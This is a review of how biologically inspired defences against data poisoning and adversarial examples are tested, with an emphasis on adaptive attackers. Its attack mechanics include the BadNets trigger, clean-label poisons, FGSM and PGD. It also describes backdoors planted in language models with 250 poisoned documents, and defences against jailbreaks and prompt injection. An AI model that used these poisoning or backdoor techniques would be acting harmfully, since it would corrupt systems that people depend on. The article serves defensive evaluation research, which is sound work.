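# Fair evaluation of biologically inspired defences against poisoned data and adaptive attackers

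## Poisoned data, biologically inspired defences and adaptive attackers

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training data so that the resulting machine-learning model misbehaves. The attack is practical because developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers have proposed many defences against poisoning and related attacks. Some copy mechanisms from immune systems, nerve cells or animal vision, on the reasoning that living things constantly cope with hostile and noisy input.

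Defences are judged by tests that are easy to get wrong. If the attack is weak, almost any defence looks strong. This problem also affects defences with no biological model, and much of what researchers know about it comes from studying them.

### Poisoning and evasion

A self-driving car may use a classifier to identify road signs in photographs. During training, the classifier adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until those answers mostly match the labels on a set of example photographs. The weights then stay fixed while the classifier labels images from the car's camera. An attacker who wants the car to drive through a junction can interfere at either stage. In a poisoning attack, they add doctored photographs to the training set. In an evasion attack, they change the input to the trained classifier, for instance by altering the pixels of a photograph too slightly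 for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

Evasion and poisoning need different kinds of access. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe a retailer that wants a competitor's email to be marked as spam. The retailer cannot use evasion because it cannot edit the competitor's messages. But it can email people inside an organisation whose mail goes into the spam filter's training set, which makes poisoning possible.

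Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the road-sign attack in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, made copies of some stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, and labelled the copies "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

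This kind of planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off (here the yellow square) is the trigger. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the model gets right. It averaged 89.3% for the backdoored network and 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so a buyer who checked only clean accuracy would probably have accepted the backdoored network. The average hides a fall in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a rise on warning signs. A tester needs both measures, since a classifier that never outputs "speed limit" has an attack success rate of zero but is useless on speed-limit signs.

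Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a contractor who trains the network for the customer and can tamper with any part of the process, though their road-sign attack used only poisoned data. Many poisoners would have less control and might not control the labels.

### Labels and quantities

An image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is a dirty-label poison, which anyone who looks through the training set can spot. A clean-label poison has the correct label, so a human check does not catch it.

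Even a correctly labelled picture can do harm. Shafahi and colleagues took a network that distinguishes dogs from fish and chose one photograph of a fish, the target, that they wanted it to classify as a dog. They then changed a photograph of a dog in small steps so that it would still look like the original to a person, but the numbers the network computes from it just before its final decision would be close to those for the target. A labeller correctly labels the altered picture as a dog. When the network trains on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the picture on the dog side, and the nearby target ends up on that side too. The attack uses no trigger and does not alter the target photograph.

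The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with one such poison and a different target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The set-up favoured the attacker, though. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every training image, however unusual. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisons per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

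Any test of a defence includes a limit on how much of the training data an attacker may poison. The usual measure is the poison rate, the number of manipulated training examples divided by the size of the training set. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates.

For large models, the poison rate may be the wrong quantity to hold constant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text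 and 0.00016% of the largest's. The count also mattered more than the rate when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The percentage alone therefore does not show whether a defence that passes at a 1% poison rate on a small image set faced plenty of poison or very little.

### Defences modelled on organisms

Immune-inspired defences usually rely on detectors. The system generates many candidate patterns, discards those that match normal data, and treats anything the remaining patterns match as suspect. It then copies useful detectors with small random variations (cloning) and stores the best ones as a memory of past attacks.

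Defences modelled on neurons change how a network's units respond. In some, a unit's output levels off under strong input, as a nerve cell's firing rate does, so increasing the input further has little effect. Others make units compete, or have them communicate in brief spikes instead of continuous values. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a competitive design called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. According to the paper, the designers of k-winners-take-all meant it to deprive attackers of useful gradients, a tactic that has a poor record.

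The visual family of defences is based on human vision. Human sight is sharp only at the centre of gaze, the eye jumps to a new point several times a second, and cells in the visual cortex respond a little differently each time to the same picture. These defences process an image at several resolutions, add random noise inside the network, or combine the answers from several points of view.

A detector can screen training data before a model learns from it, whereas saturation or noise acts when a trained model processes an input, which is also when evasion attacks happen. Most of the biologically inspired defences with a published test against an adaptive attacker target evasion, so the results apply to poisoning only by analogy, and each use of that analogy needs its own justification.

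### How an attacker uses gradients

An evasion attack needs a limit, or the attacker could paint over a sign entirely. This limit is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, a common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount, ε. Robust accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on images that an attacker has changed within that limit. For poisoning, the corresponding limits are the number of poisons and whether the attacker may set their labels.

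Within the limit, the attacker looks for the changes that do the most damage, and the gradient points to them. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An evasion attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so that it rises. (The dog-and-fish poisons came from gradients too.)

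Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss.

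Tiny changes to many pixels can mislead a network because their effects add up. If a unit sums n pixel values with weights of average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the sum by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when each change is too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's classification of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

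FGSM assumes that the slope at the starting image holds all the way to the limit, and in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and works out the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the natural strong attack among those that use gradients:

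$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and t counts the steps. Π is the projection in the method's name. If a step carries any pixel beyond the limit, Π moves it back to the edge. The attacker can also start from several random points inside the limit and keep the best result.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not have the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe its answers. One black-box method is to build adversarial examples on a substitute network, because they often fool the real one too.

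Mądry and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They tested a network that had been trained on PGD-altered images as a defence, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale that runs to 255. Every row below is for this network.

| Attack on the defended network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
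| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD on an undefended substitute | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD on a separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD, white-box | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, white-box | 45.8% |

A researcher who ran only the test in the second row could have reported that an attack lowers the defended network's accuracy by barely more than one point, when the test in the last row shows a loss of more than forty points. The 45.8% figure is still only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it further, and computing the true worst case is infeasible for most networks.

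One-step tests can produce accuracy figures that cannot be true. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested its defence only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square.

### Adaptive attacks and per-input scores

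Standard FGSM and PGD are fixed attacks, designed without regard to the defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model.

Suppose the road-sign classifier adds random noise inside the network, as some vision-inspired defences do. A standard attack computes a gradient under one draw of the noise, but the noise is different on the next run, so the gradient no longer matches the network. An adaptive attacker knows about the noise and averages the gradient over many draws. If the defence instead filters training data, an adaptive attacker would craft poisoned examples that pass the filter. Under the same definition, if the designers change the defence after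 it fails a test, the old attack is no longer adaptive and someone has to design a new one.

A tester will normally try several attacks, which raises the matter of how to combine them. The obvious way is to work out the robust accuracy under each attack and report the lowest figure. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by whichever attack does best on it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \min_{a \in A} f(a(x))$$

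A is the set of attacks, a(x) is the input after attack a, and f is 1 if the classifier still labels the input correctly and 0 otherwise. An input counts as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

For example, a classifier might be tested on 100 photographs of stop signs under two attacks. Attack A fools it only on photographs 1 to 50, and attack B only on photographs 51 to 100. The classifier gets 50 photographs right under either attack alone, so reporting only the stronger attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The per-input rule gives 0%, because each photograph is misclassified under one of the attacks.

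The second figure is the accurate one for a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the classifier and can try both attacks on it privately, then use whichever works. Carlini and colleagues note that the gap between the two figures is often small in practice, since the strongest attack tends to succeed wherever the weaker ones do. They still recommend the rule, partly because it prevents claims that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. The rule applies only partly to poisoning, because the attacker must choose the poisoned training data before the model exists and cannot pick a different poison for each later input.

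### Fairness in both directions

In a fair test, the attacker must know how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from security engineering, which is to assume that the enemy has the design and to rely only on secrets such as keys. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep some values secret if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

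An attacker's ignorance of the defence is a poor basis for a claim of security, because the claim then holds only until someone reads the paper describing the defence. Some attackers who leave doctored pictures on the web do not know which defence they will face, but Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an unaware attacker a bare minimum.

An adaptive attack takes effort as well as knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly test a new defence with an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. Computing time should not be an obstacle. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. The defender also has the heavier burden of proof, because one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to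 make a credible case that no attack within the threat model would work.

The test must also be fair to the defender, which mainly means keeping to the stated threat model. If designers claim that their defence withstands changes up to a certain size, the claim is not refuted by an attack that uses larger changes or limits them by a different measure of size. Carlini and colleagues regard such results as useful research, because they show where a defence stops helping, but do not count them as breaking the defence. Likewise, a defence built for clean-label poisons should not be judged on poisons with wrong labels, provided its designers stated the restriction.

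Bugs in attack code can also distort the result in either direction. A bug that lets the attack change pixels by more than the permitted limit makes a sound defence look broken. More often, in the experience of Carlini and colleagues, a correctable error makes the attack fail, and the defence looks stronger than it is. They recommend running any new attack first on models known to be weak. If it cannot break those, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

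A fair test also needs baselines. When Gu and colleagues tested a network trained on clean data on road signs with the yellow square, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the sticker made the signs harder to recognise. A network they had poisoned to misclassify signs with the square scored 1.3% on them. About eight points of the lost accuracy would have occurred without any backdoor, and a test that lacked the clean network would have attributed them to the poison. Judging a defence also requires a run on the same poisoned training set with the defence switched off. If the attack success rate is low in that run too, the defence has not yet been tested against a working attack.

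## What designers of immune-inspired defences have tested

RAILS, the Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, is an image classifier that imitates how B-cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, adapt to an infection. A University of Michigan group built it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *RAILS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) say the approach could also handle attacks on training data, but they tested it only against evasion. In a longer version with the same title, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) added more attacks but again tested only evasion.

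### The classifier underneath

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training images. Given a new image, it finds the k most similar ones and lets their labels vote. Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity for photographs, so in 2018 Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed a deep version, DkNN, which compares images by what they produce inside a trained network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, the activations. In every layer, DkNN looks for the training images whose activations lie closest to those of the new image, then adds up the votes:

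$$y = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l^{c}(x)$$

Here x is the new image, L is the number of layers, and p is the probability of class c estimated from the neighbours in layer l. An evasion attack designed to change the network's final answer may leave many of these neighbours in place. But it can also bring in enough neighbours of the wrong class for that class to win the vote, which RAILS is meant to prevent.

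### Flocking, expansion, maturation and the vote

When a foreign molecule enters the body, B-cells that bind to it gather in the lymph nodes and multiply, with mutations. The best binders multiply again, and over several rounds the population comes to fit the molecule closely. Immunologists call the strength of binding affinity. In RAILS the new image plays the part of the foreign molecule and training images play the B-cells. The affinity of two images is the distance between their activations with a minus sign in front:

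$$A(x_1, x_2) = -\lVert f_l(x_1) - f_l(x_2) \rVert_2$$

where f gives the activations at layer l. Two images with the same activations have an affinity of zero, and all other pairs score below that.

In its first working step, called flocking, RAILS finds the k training images nearest to the input within each class. For a doctored stop sign, it might take the ten nearest stop signs, the ten nearest speed-limit signs and so on. Every class starts with the same number of images, so the attack cannot cause the true class to be outnumbered at this point.

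In clonal expansion, RAILS copies these neighbours, with small random changes, until the population reaches a set size (1,000 in the 2020 paper and 100 in the 2021 one). Affinity maturation then breeds the population for several generations. RAILS draws parents with probability proportional to exp(A/τ), where A is the parent's affinity to the new image and τ controls how strongly the draw favours close matches. Two parents of the same class produce a child that inherits their label and takes each pixel from one of them. The child may then mutate. For CIFAR-10, RAILS breeds activations from an early layer instead of pixels.

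After the last generation, the 5% of the population closest to the new image vote on its class. RAILS can also store the top 25% as a memory for use against later attacks.

Wang and colleagues state that their defence rests on the hypothesis that an attack moves an image only a little way from its true class, so descendants of that class should have a better chance of getting close to the altered image. An attacker who knew the design would look for small changes that make the hypothesis false.

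### Gains and their price

Wang and colleagues used three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10. The attack in the table is PGD, with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two. The limit ε is measured on a brightness scale that runs to 255.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, DkNN | Clean accuracy, RAILS | Robust accuracy, DkNN | Robust accuracy, RAILS | Gain in points |
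|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 60 | 97.99% | 97.95% | 71.05% | 76.67% | 5.62 |
| SVHN, ε = 8 | 93.18% | 90.62% | 35.70% | 48.26% | 12.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (2020) | 74.00% | 74.00% | 38.26% | 43.00% | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (2021) | 86.63% | 82.00% | 41.69% | 52.01% | 10.32 |

*Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*, a 2021 workshop paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, also reports the larger CIFAR-10 gain. Between the two sets of CIFAR-10 results, the group changed the underlying network, training it on stronger adversarial examples, and shrank the population. The gain more than doubled, but RAILS's clean accuracy was now 4.63 percentage points below DkNN's. Wang and colleagues describe this as no appreciable loss, but whether that is true depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally serious, the 2021 version classifies more CIFAR-10 images correctly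 than DkNN only when attackers have altered more than about 31% of them.

RAILS also takes time, because it breeds a new population for every image. In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues report that this takes just under a tenth of a second per CIFAR-10 image. They propose a screening step, called sensing, that would send only suspicious images through the full process, but they left it out of their main results. At their example setting, it would flag 95% of adversarial images and 56% of clean ones.

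The evidence that the memory helps is weaker. When Wang and colleagues added 3,000 stored examples to DkNN's training set, its accuracy on 1,000 adversarial digits rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, a difference of 23 images. They give no margin of error. The memory could also create a new weakness, because RAILS derives the stored examples from the images it receives. Anyone who can send it images therefore has some influence over its future training data and could try to poison it. Wang and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

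### Which stages the attacks reached

Wang and colleagues do not state which model supplied the gradients for PGD, but their description fits an attack on the network alone. In one experiment, they report that PGD cut the network's accuracy to 32.57% and that RAILS then raised it to 54.3%, as if both had classified the same altered images. Standard PGD would also have been hard to apply to the rest of RAILS, because random draws and a ranked cut-off do not provide usable gradients. If this reading is right, the PGD figures come from adversarial examples built on one classifier and tested on another. Mądry and colleagues' tests of their own defended network showed how much this can overstate a defence's robustness.

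The 2021 paper covers eight attacks. One of them, the ASK-Attack, targets the flocking stage of RAILS, though the same group had designed it for nearest-neighbour classifiers. With ε at 8, it reduced RAILS's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.5%, compared with 52.01% under PGD. An appendix reports a lower figure, 41.2%, for the attack applied to only one layer. RAILS therefore did worse against an attack that targeted one of its stages, but it still did better than DkNN, which scored 37.8% and 34% under the same two attacks.

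Wang and colleagues next used a harder data set, CIFAR-100, and kept PGD, AutoAttack and Boundary Attack, which they called the three most powerful attacks. They dropped the ASK-Attack, although RAILS had still reached 70.6% accuracy under Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10.

Two of the eight attacks, Boundary Attack and Square Attack, need only a classifier's outputs, so an attacker could run them against the whole of RAILS, including its evolution step. Wang and colleagues do not report whether they did this. They ran short versions of both attacks, with 30 steps of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and at most 500 of Boundary Attack, while testers commonly allow thousands. RAILS kept 74.5% accuracy under Square Attack with ε at 20, far above the 52.01% it kept under PGD with ε at 8. Square Attack did less damage even though it was allowed larger changes to the images, so it was probably too weak to be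 a useful test.

AutoAttack, a standard package that includes improved versions of PGD, should do at least as much damage as plain PGD. But RAILS scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD on both CIFAR-10 (52.84%) and CIFAR-100 (42.84%, against 41.35% under PGD). The undefended network also scored higher under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, so the cause may be how the group ran the package rather than RAILS itself.

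None of the descriptions includes an attack that follows an image through expansion and maturation. Wang and colleagues measured what maturation contributes. With it switched off, robust accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.65% on 2,000 images, so most of the robustness in that experiment came from the adversarially trained network and the neighbour search. An informed attacker might take away more than those 3.55 points, because someone who can steer the breeding towards the wrong class might make maturation lower accuracy. However, an attack on flocking probably carries through to the later stages to some extent, because children resemble their parents.

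A direct test would have been feasible. The tester could have treated RAILS as a black box, queried it repeatedly and averaged out its randomness. At a tenth of a second per query, 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images would have taken less than six days on one graphics processor.

### The comparison with mouse B-cells

Wang and colleagues also compared RAILS with living cells. They immunised mice with lysozyme, a protein from egg white, then cultured the mice's B-cells with either lysozyme again or ovalbumin, another egg protein. The mice were from a strain engineered to have fluorescent B-cells, and the group used the cells' brightness as a stand-in for affinity. They took five measurements over ten days and drew a smooth curve through them. For the computer comparison, they used CIFAR-10 pictures of a cat and a deer. They had RAILS select its starting population for the cat, then try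 to adapt that population to each picture.

In both halves, affinity reached a high level only when the second exposure matched the first. In those cases it dipped along the way, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a phase of exploration before selection takes over.

Five measurements of a proxy are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and the group's descriptions of that shape vary. In the 2020 paper, affinity dips at the start and then climbs steadily, while in the 2021 paper it rises, falls and rises again. The group also calls ovalbumin "very different" from lysozyme in one passage and "similar but non-identical" in a caption. More importantly for judging the defence, the experiment compares how two systems adapt to something new, without anyone trying to defeat the B-cells. The mouse data therefore have no bearing on an adversary who designs an input to mislead the adaptation.

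### An immune system for face recognition

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested their defence against attacks that used some knowledge of how it works. The system is meant to counter evasion by cleaning a photograph before it reaches a face recogniser.

The cleaning relies on an old technique called eigenfaces. A photograph of a face is approximately an average face plus a weighted sum of standard patterns, the eigenvectors, which capture the main ways in which faces differ. Ren and colleagues keep the 1,500 most important patterns and define an "antibody" as a selection from them:

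$$x_{\text{clean}} = E E^{\top}(x - \bar{x}) + \bar{x}$$

Here x is the photograph, x̄ is the average face, and E is a matrix whose columns are the selected patterns. Anything in the photograph that the selected patterns cannot represent disappears, ideally including the attacker's noise.

A neural network chooses a separate antibody, which is a set of eigenvectors, for each photograph. It summarises the noise in the photograph, compares the summary with 128 stored noise patterns and gives each eigenvector a probability of selection. During training, the system draws ten antibodies from these probabilities, which is its version of cloning and mutation. It scores each antibody by how well the cleaned photograph matches the original, minus a penalty for using many eigenvectors, and then adjusts the network to make antibodies with above-average scores more likely. By the end of training, an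 antibody contains about 500 eigenvectors, and almost all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Ren and colleagues measured the equal error rate on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. A recogniser can wrongly reject a matching pair or wrongly accept a mismatched one, and a stricter threshold increases wrong rejections while reducing wrong acceptances. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Lower is better, and a rate above 50% means the attacker has made the recogniser worse than guessing. In addition to FGSM and PGD, they used the DeepFool attack, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes.

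| Test | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% |
| Defence, fixed attack | 1.01% | 4.46% | 5.01% | 14.19% |
| Defence, adaptive attack | – | 10.76% | 24.92% | 38.68% |

The low error in the second row, 14.19% under PGD, rose to 38.68% in the third when Ren and colleagues made one change to the attack. They passed each photograph through a filter made of all 1,500 patterns before computing the attack's gradient. Every antibody is a subset of those patterns, so the filter steered the attack away from noise that every antibody would remove.

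A better-informed attacker could probably push this figure higher. A finished antibody drops about two-thirds of the 1,500 patterns, and the attacker here could not tell which ones, so some of the attack's noise went into patterns that the defence then discarded. A neural network selects the patterns, and an attacker with white-box access could include that network in the gradient calculation. The selection probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that randomness would interfere little. Ren and colleagues already had most of what this requires, because while training the defence they created adversarial examples by running FGSM through a slowly updated copy of the whole system. Running many steps of PGD through the finished system would have tested the defence more directly.

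They offer two reassurances about the adaptive results. First, they say their defence still does better than most of the eight rivals they compared it with. It beats six under PGD but only four under each of FGSM and DeepFool, although the comparison puts their system at a disadvantage because the rivals faced only fixed attacks. Second, they report that the adaptive noise does less harm to an undefended recogniser, with an error of 54.86% under PGD instead of 99.71%. They take this as a sign that attackers must give something up to get past the defence, but that loss doesn't matter to someone attacking the defended system.

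The most informative comparison is with PIN, an earlier method that also filters faces with eigenvectors but does not tailor the filter to each photograph. The gap between the two roughly measures what the immune mechanism adds. Under fixed PGD the gap is large, 29.77% against 14.19%. On a ready-made set of adversarial faces it narrows to 21.95% against 20.43%. When Ren and colleagues simulated an adversarial sticker on the forehead, PIN identified 97.6% of faces correctly and the immune system 98.4%. PIN was not included in the adaptive test, so these experiments do not show whether the immune mechanism helps against an attacker who knows about it.

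AAAI, a large AI conference, reprinted the paper's abstract in March 2026. Ren and colleagues report in the abstract that the method outperforms the best existing defences, but they don't mention the adaptive test there.

### Immune-inspired defences against poisoned training data

Mohabir and Leung (2025) address poisoning directly in *Preventing Model Poisoning Through Artificial Immune Networks*. An artificial immune network is a population of detectors modelled on B-cells. The detectors clone themselves with mutations and also stimulate or suppress one another, following a theory that B-cells respond to each other as well as to invaders. Mohabir and Leung say in their abstract that such networks can detect and neutralise manipulated data. The abstract does not give a data set, type of poison, poison rate or measure of success, or mention an attacker who knows the defence, so readers cannot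 weigh this proposal as evidence.

An earlier student poster, Mohabir's *Can Artificial Immune Systems Serve as the Antidote?* (2023), shows the intended use more clearly. Mohabir wanted to protect models that monitor computer networks for intruders. An attacker can poison such a model by adding slightly altered data that passes for harmless, until the model lets real attacks through.

Other recent work applies immune ideas to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. A malicious device can send a harmful update. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) describes SSVAX, a defence for devices that learn together which radio frequencies are free. Unlike many such defences, SSVAX does not assume that most devices are honest. The server uses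 its own labelled data to simulate malicious updates, the "vaccine", and trains a filter on them. The defence is only as general as the simulation, so the hardest test would be harmful updates unlike those in the vaccine.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) takes its name from immunology but uses no immune mechanism. It tests a defence against backdoors on a language model fine-tuned on poisoned examples, which taught it to give harmful answers whenever a trigger token appeared. During fine-tuning, the defender adds an instruction saying that the model is malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token. After training, the defender removes the instruction, and the trigger then mostly fails. The defender does not need to know the trigger or which examples contain it, but does have to guess roughly what form the backdoor takes, because instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less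 effective. A poisoner who had read the paper might choose an ordinary word or a topic as the trigger, since an instruction about unusual tokens would not describe it.

Two further systems defend trained language models and build up a memory as they run. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. When its detector finds one, the system stores it with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the collection. *AgentAntibody* (2026) defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Its stored "antibodies" change when users report a successful attack or a false alarm. Both systems learn from material that an attacker may have written, as RAILS does with its memory, and both have some protection against learning the wrong lesson. *Test-Time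 Immunization* mixes ordinary questions and answers into the fine-tuning so that the model does not start refusing everything. *AgentAntibody* treats its own decision to block something as weaker evidence than a user's report.

| Defence | What the attacker manipulates | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|
| RAILS (Wang and colleagues) | Input images | Knows the network and, in one attack, the neighbour search |
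| Face-recognition immune system (Ren and colleagues) | Photographs of faces | Knows the recogniser and, in one test, the 1,500 patterns |
| Artificial immune network (Mohabir and Leung) | Training data | Knowledge of the defence not specified in the abstract |
| SSVAX (*Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*) | Updates to a shared model | May control most of the devices |
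| *Inoculation Prompting* | Fine-tuning data | Plants a trigger that the defender does not know |
| *Test-Time Immunization* | Prompts | Writes prompts to get around refusals |
| *AgentAntibody* | Material that an agent reads | Hides instructions and may reword them |

### What a fixed attack can settle

Designers have good reasons to start with fixed attacks. If a defence fails against PGD aimed at the undefended network, there is no need to build a more sophisticated attack. Switching one component off, as Wang and colleagues did with maturation, shows whether the biologically inspired part improves the defence. The same experiments also show how much clean accuracy is lost and how much computing time is added.

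Scores from fixed tests do not carry over to an attacker who knows the defence, and no standard correction would fix them. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, when the attacker knew the 1,500 patterns, the error rose by a factor of 2.4 under FGSM, 2.7 under PGD and 5 under DeepFool. FGSM and DeepFool had produced similar errors in the fixed tests, 4.46% and 5.01%, but when both attacks took the patterns into account, DeepFool caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM.

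## What surveys and checklists say about current testing

Designers of immune-inspired defences rely on fixed attacks for testing, as many other researchers do. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published the fullest count so far of how researchers test defences against poisoning. They read 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about fifteen of the defences. None of these copies an immune system, a nerve cell or animal vision, but the testing habits they recorded have little to do with how a defence works.

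### How researchers test backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues collected the 181 backdoor-defence papers published at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, from 2018 to 2025. They added two more papers, Fine-Pruning and STRIP, because other researchers often use them for comparison. Coverage of 2025 is incomplete because one large conference had not yet taken place.

They read the papers by hand and recorded the same facts about each in a spreadsheet, including the data sets, networks, attacks, poison rates, what the defender needs to have, and whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker. They do not report whether two people coded the same papers independently. This omission matters little for facts such as the data set, but it matters more for whether an attack is adaptive, because deciding that takes judgement.

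| Feature of the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% (AI venues 55%, security venues 67%) |
| Uses MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Uses ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Reports attack success rate | AI venues 65%, security venues 80% |
| Reports clean accuracy | AI venues 48%, security venues 39% |
| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Reports how stealthy the attacks were | 9 of 183 papers |
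| Publishes source code | About 80% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small and easy. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is closer to what a company might train on. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues say that 73% of defences are tested "only" on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the word "only" is probably a mistake, because they also found that most papers use three data sets.

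The figures for clean accuracy are surprisingly low, given that a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the network.

Stealth matters because an attack can be hidden in one place and obvious in another. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. People hardly notice the warping, but it produces activations inside the network that stand out. Adap-Blend's trigger is visible in the image, while its activations look like those of clean data. A filter that looks for odd activations might catch every WaNet poison and miss Adap-Blend entirely.

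Most papers test between one and five attacks, usually old ones with visible triggers and wrong labels. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. Nearly 60% of the defences inspect or repair a network after training, and a third change the training process. Fewer than 5% clean the data before training, as an immune-inspired detector would if it screened a training set. Designers of such detectors therefore have few published tests to copy.

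### "Almost never" or 58%

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know how they work, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 58%. Their arithmetic is correct, since 55% of the 133 papers from AI venues and 67% of the 48 from security venues make about 105 papers, or 58% of the total.

Both statements could be true if "consider" covers work that falls well short of a proper test. Some papers may only discuss an adaptive attacker. Others may run a published attack such as Adap-Blend, which was built to get past a whole family of defences, and call it adaptive. Neither would meet the definition of Athalye and colleagues, which requires an attack designed for the defence under test. The spreadsheet separately records what each paper assumed the attacker knew, but Abad and colleagues do not say how many of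 the 58% gave the attacker full knowledge. The introduction may also be exaggerated. Until someone checks the papers against the strict definition, 58% is best treated as an upper limit.

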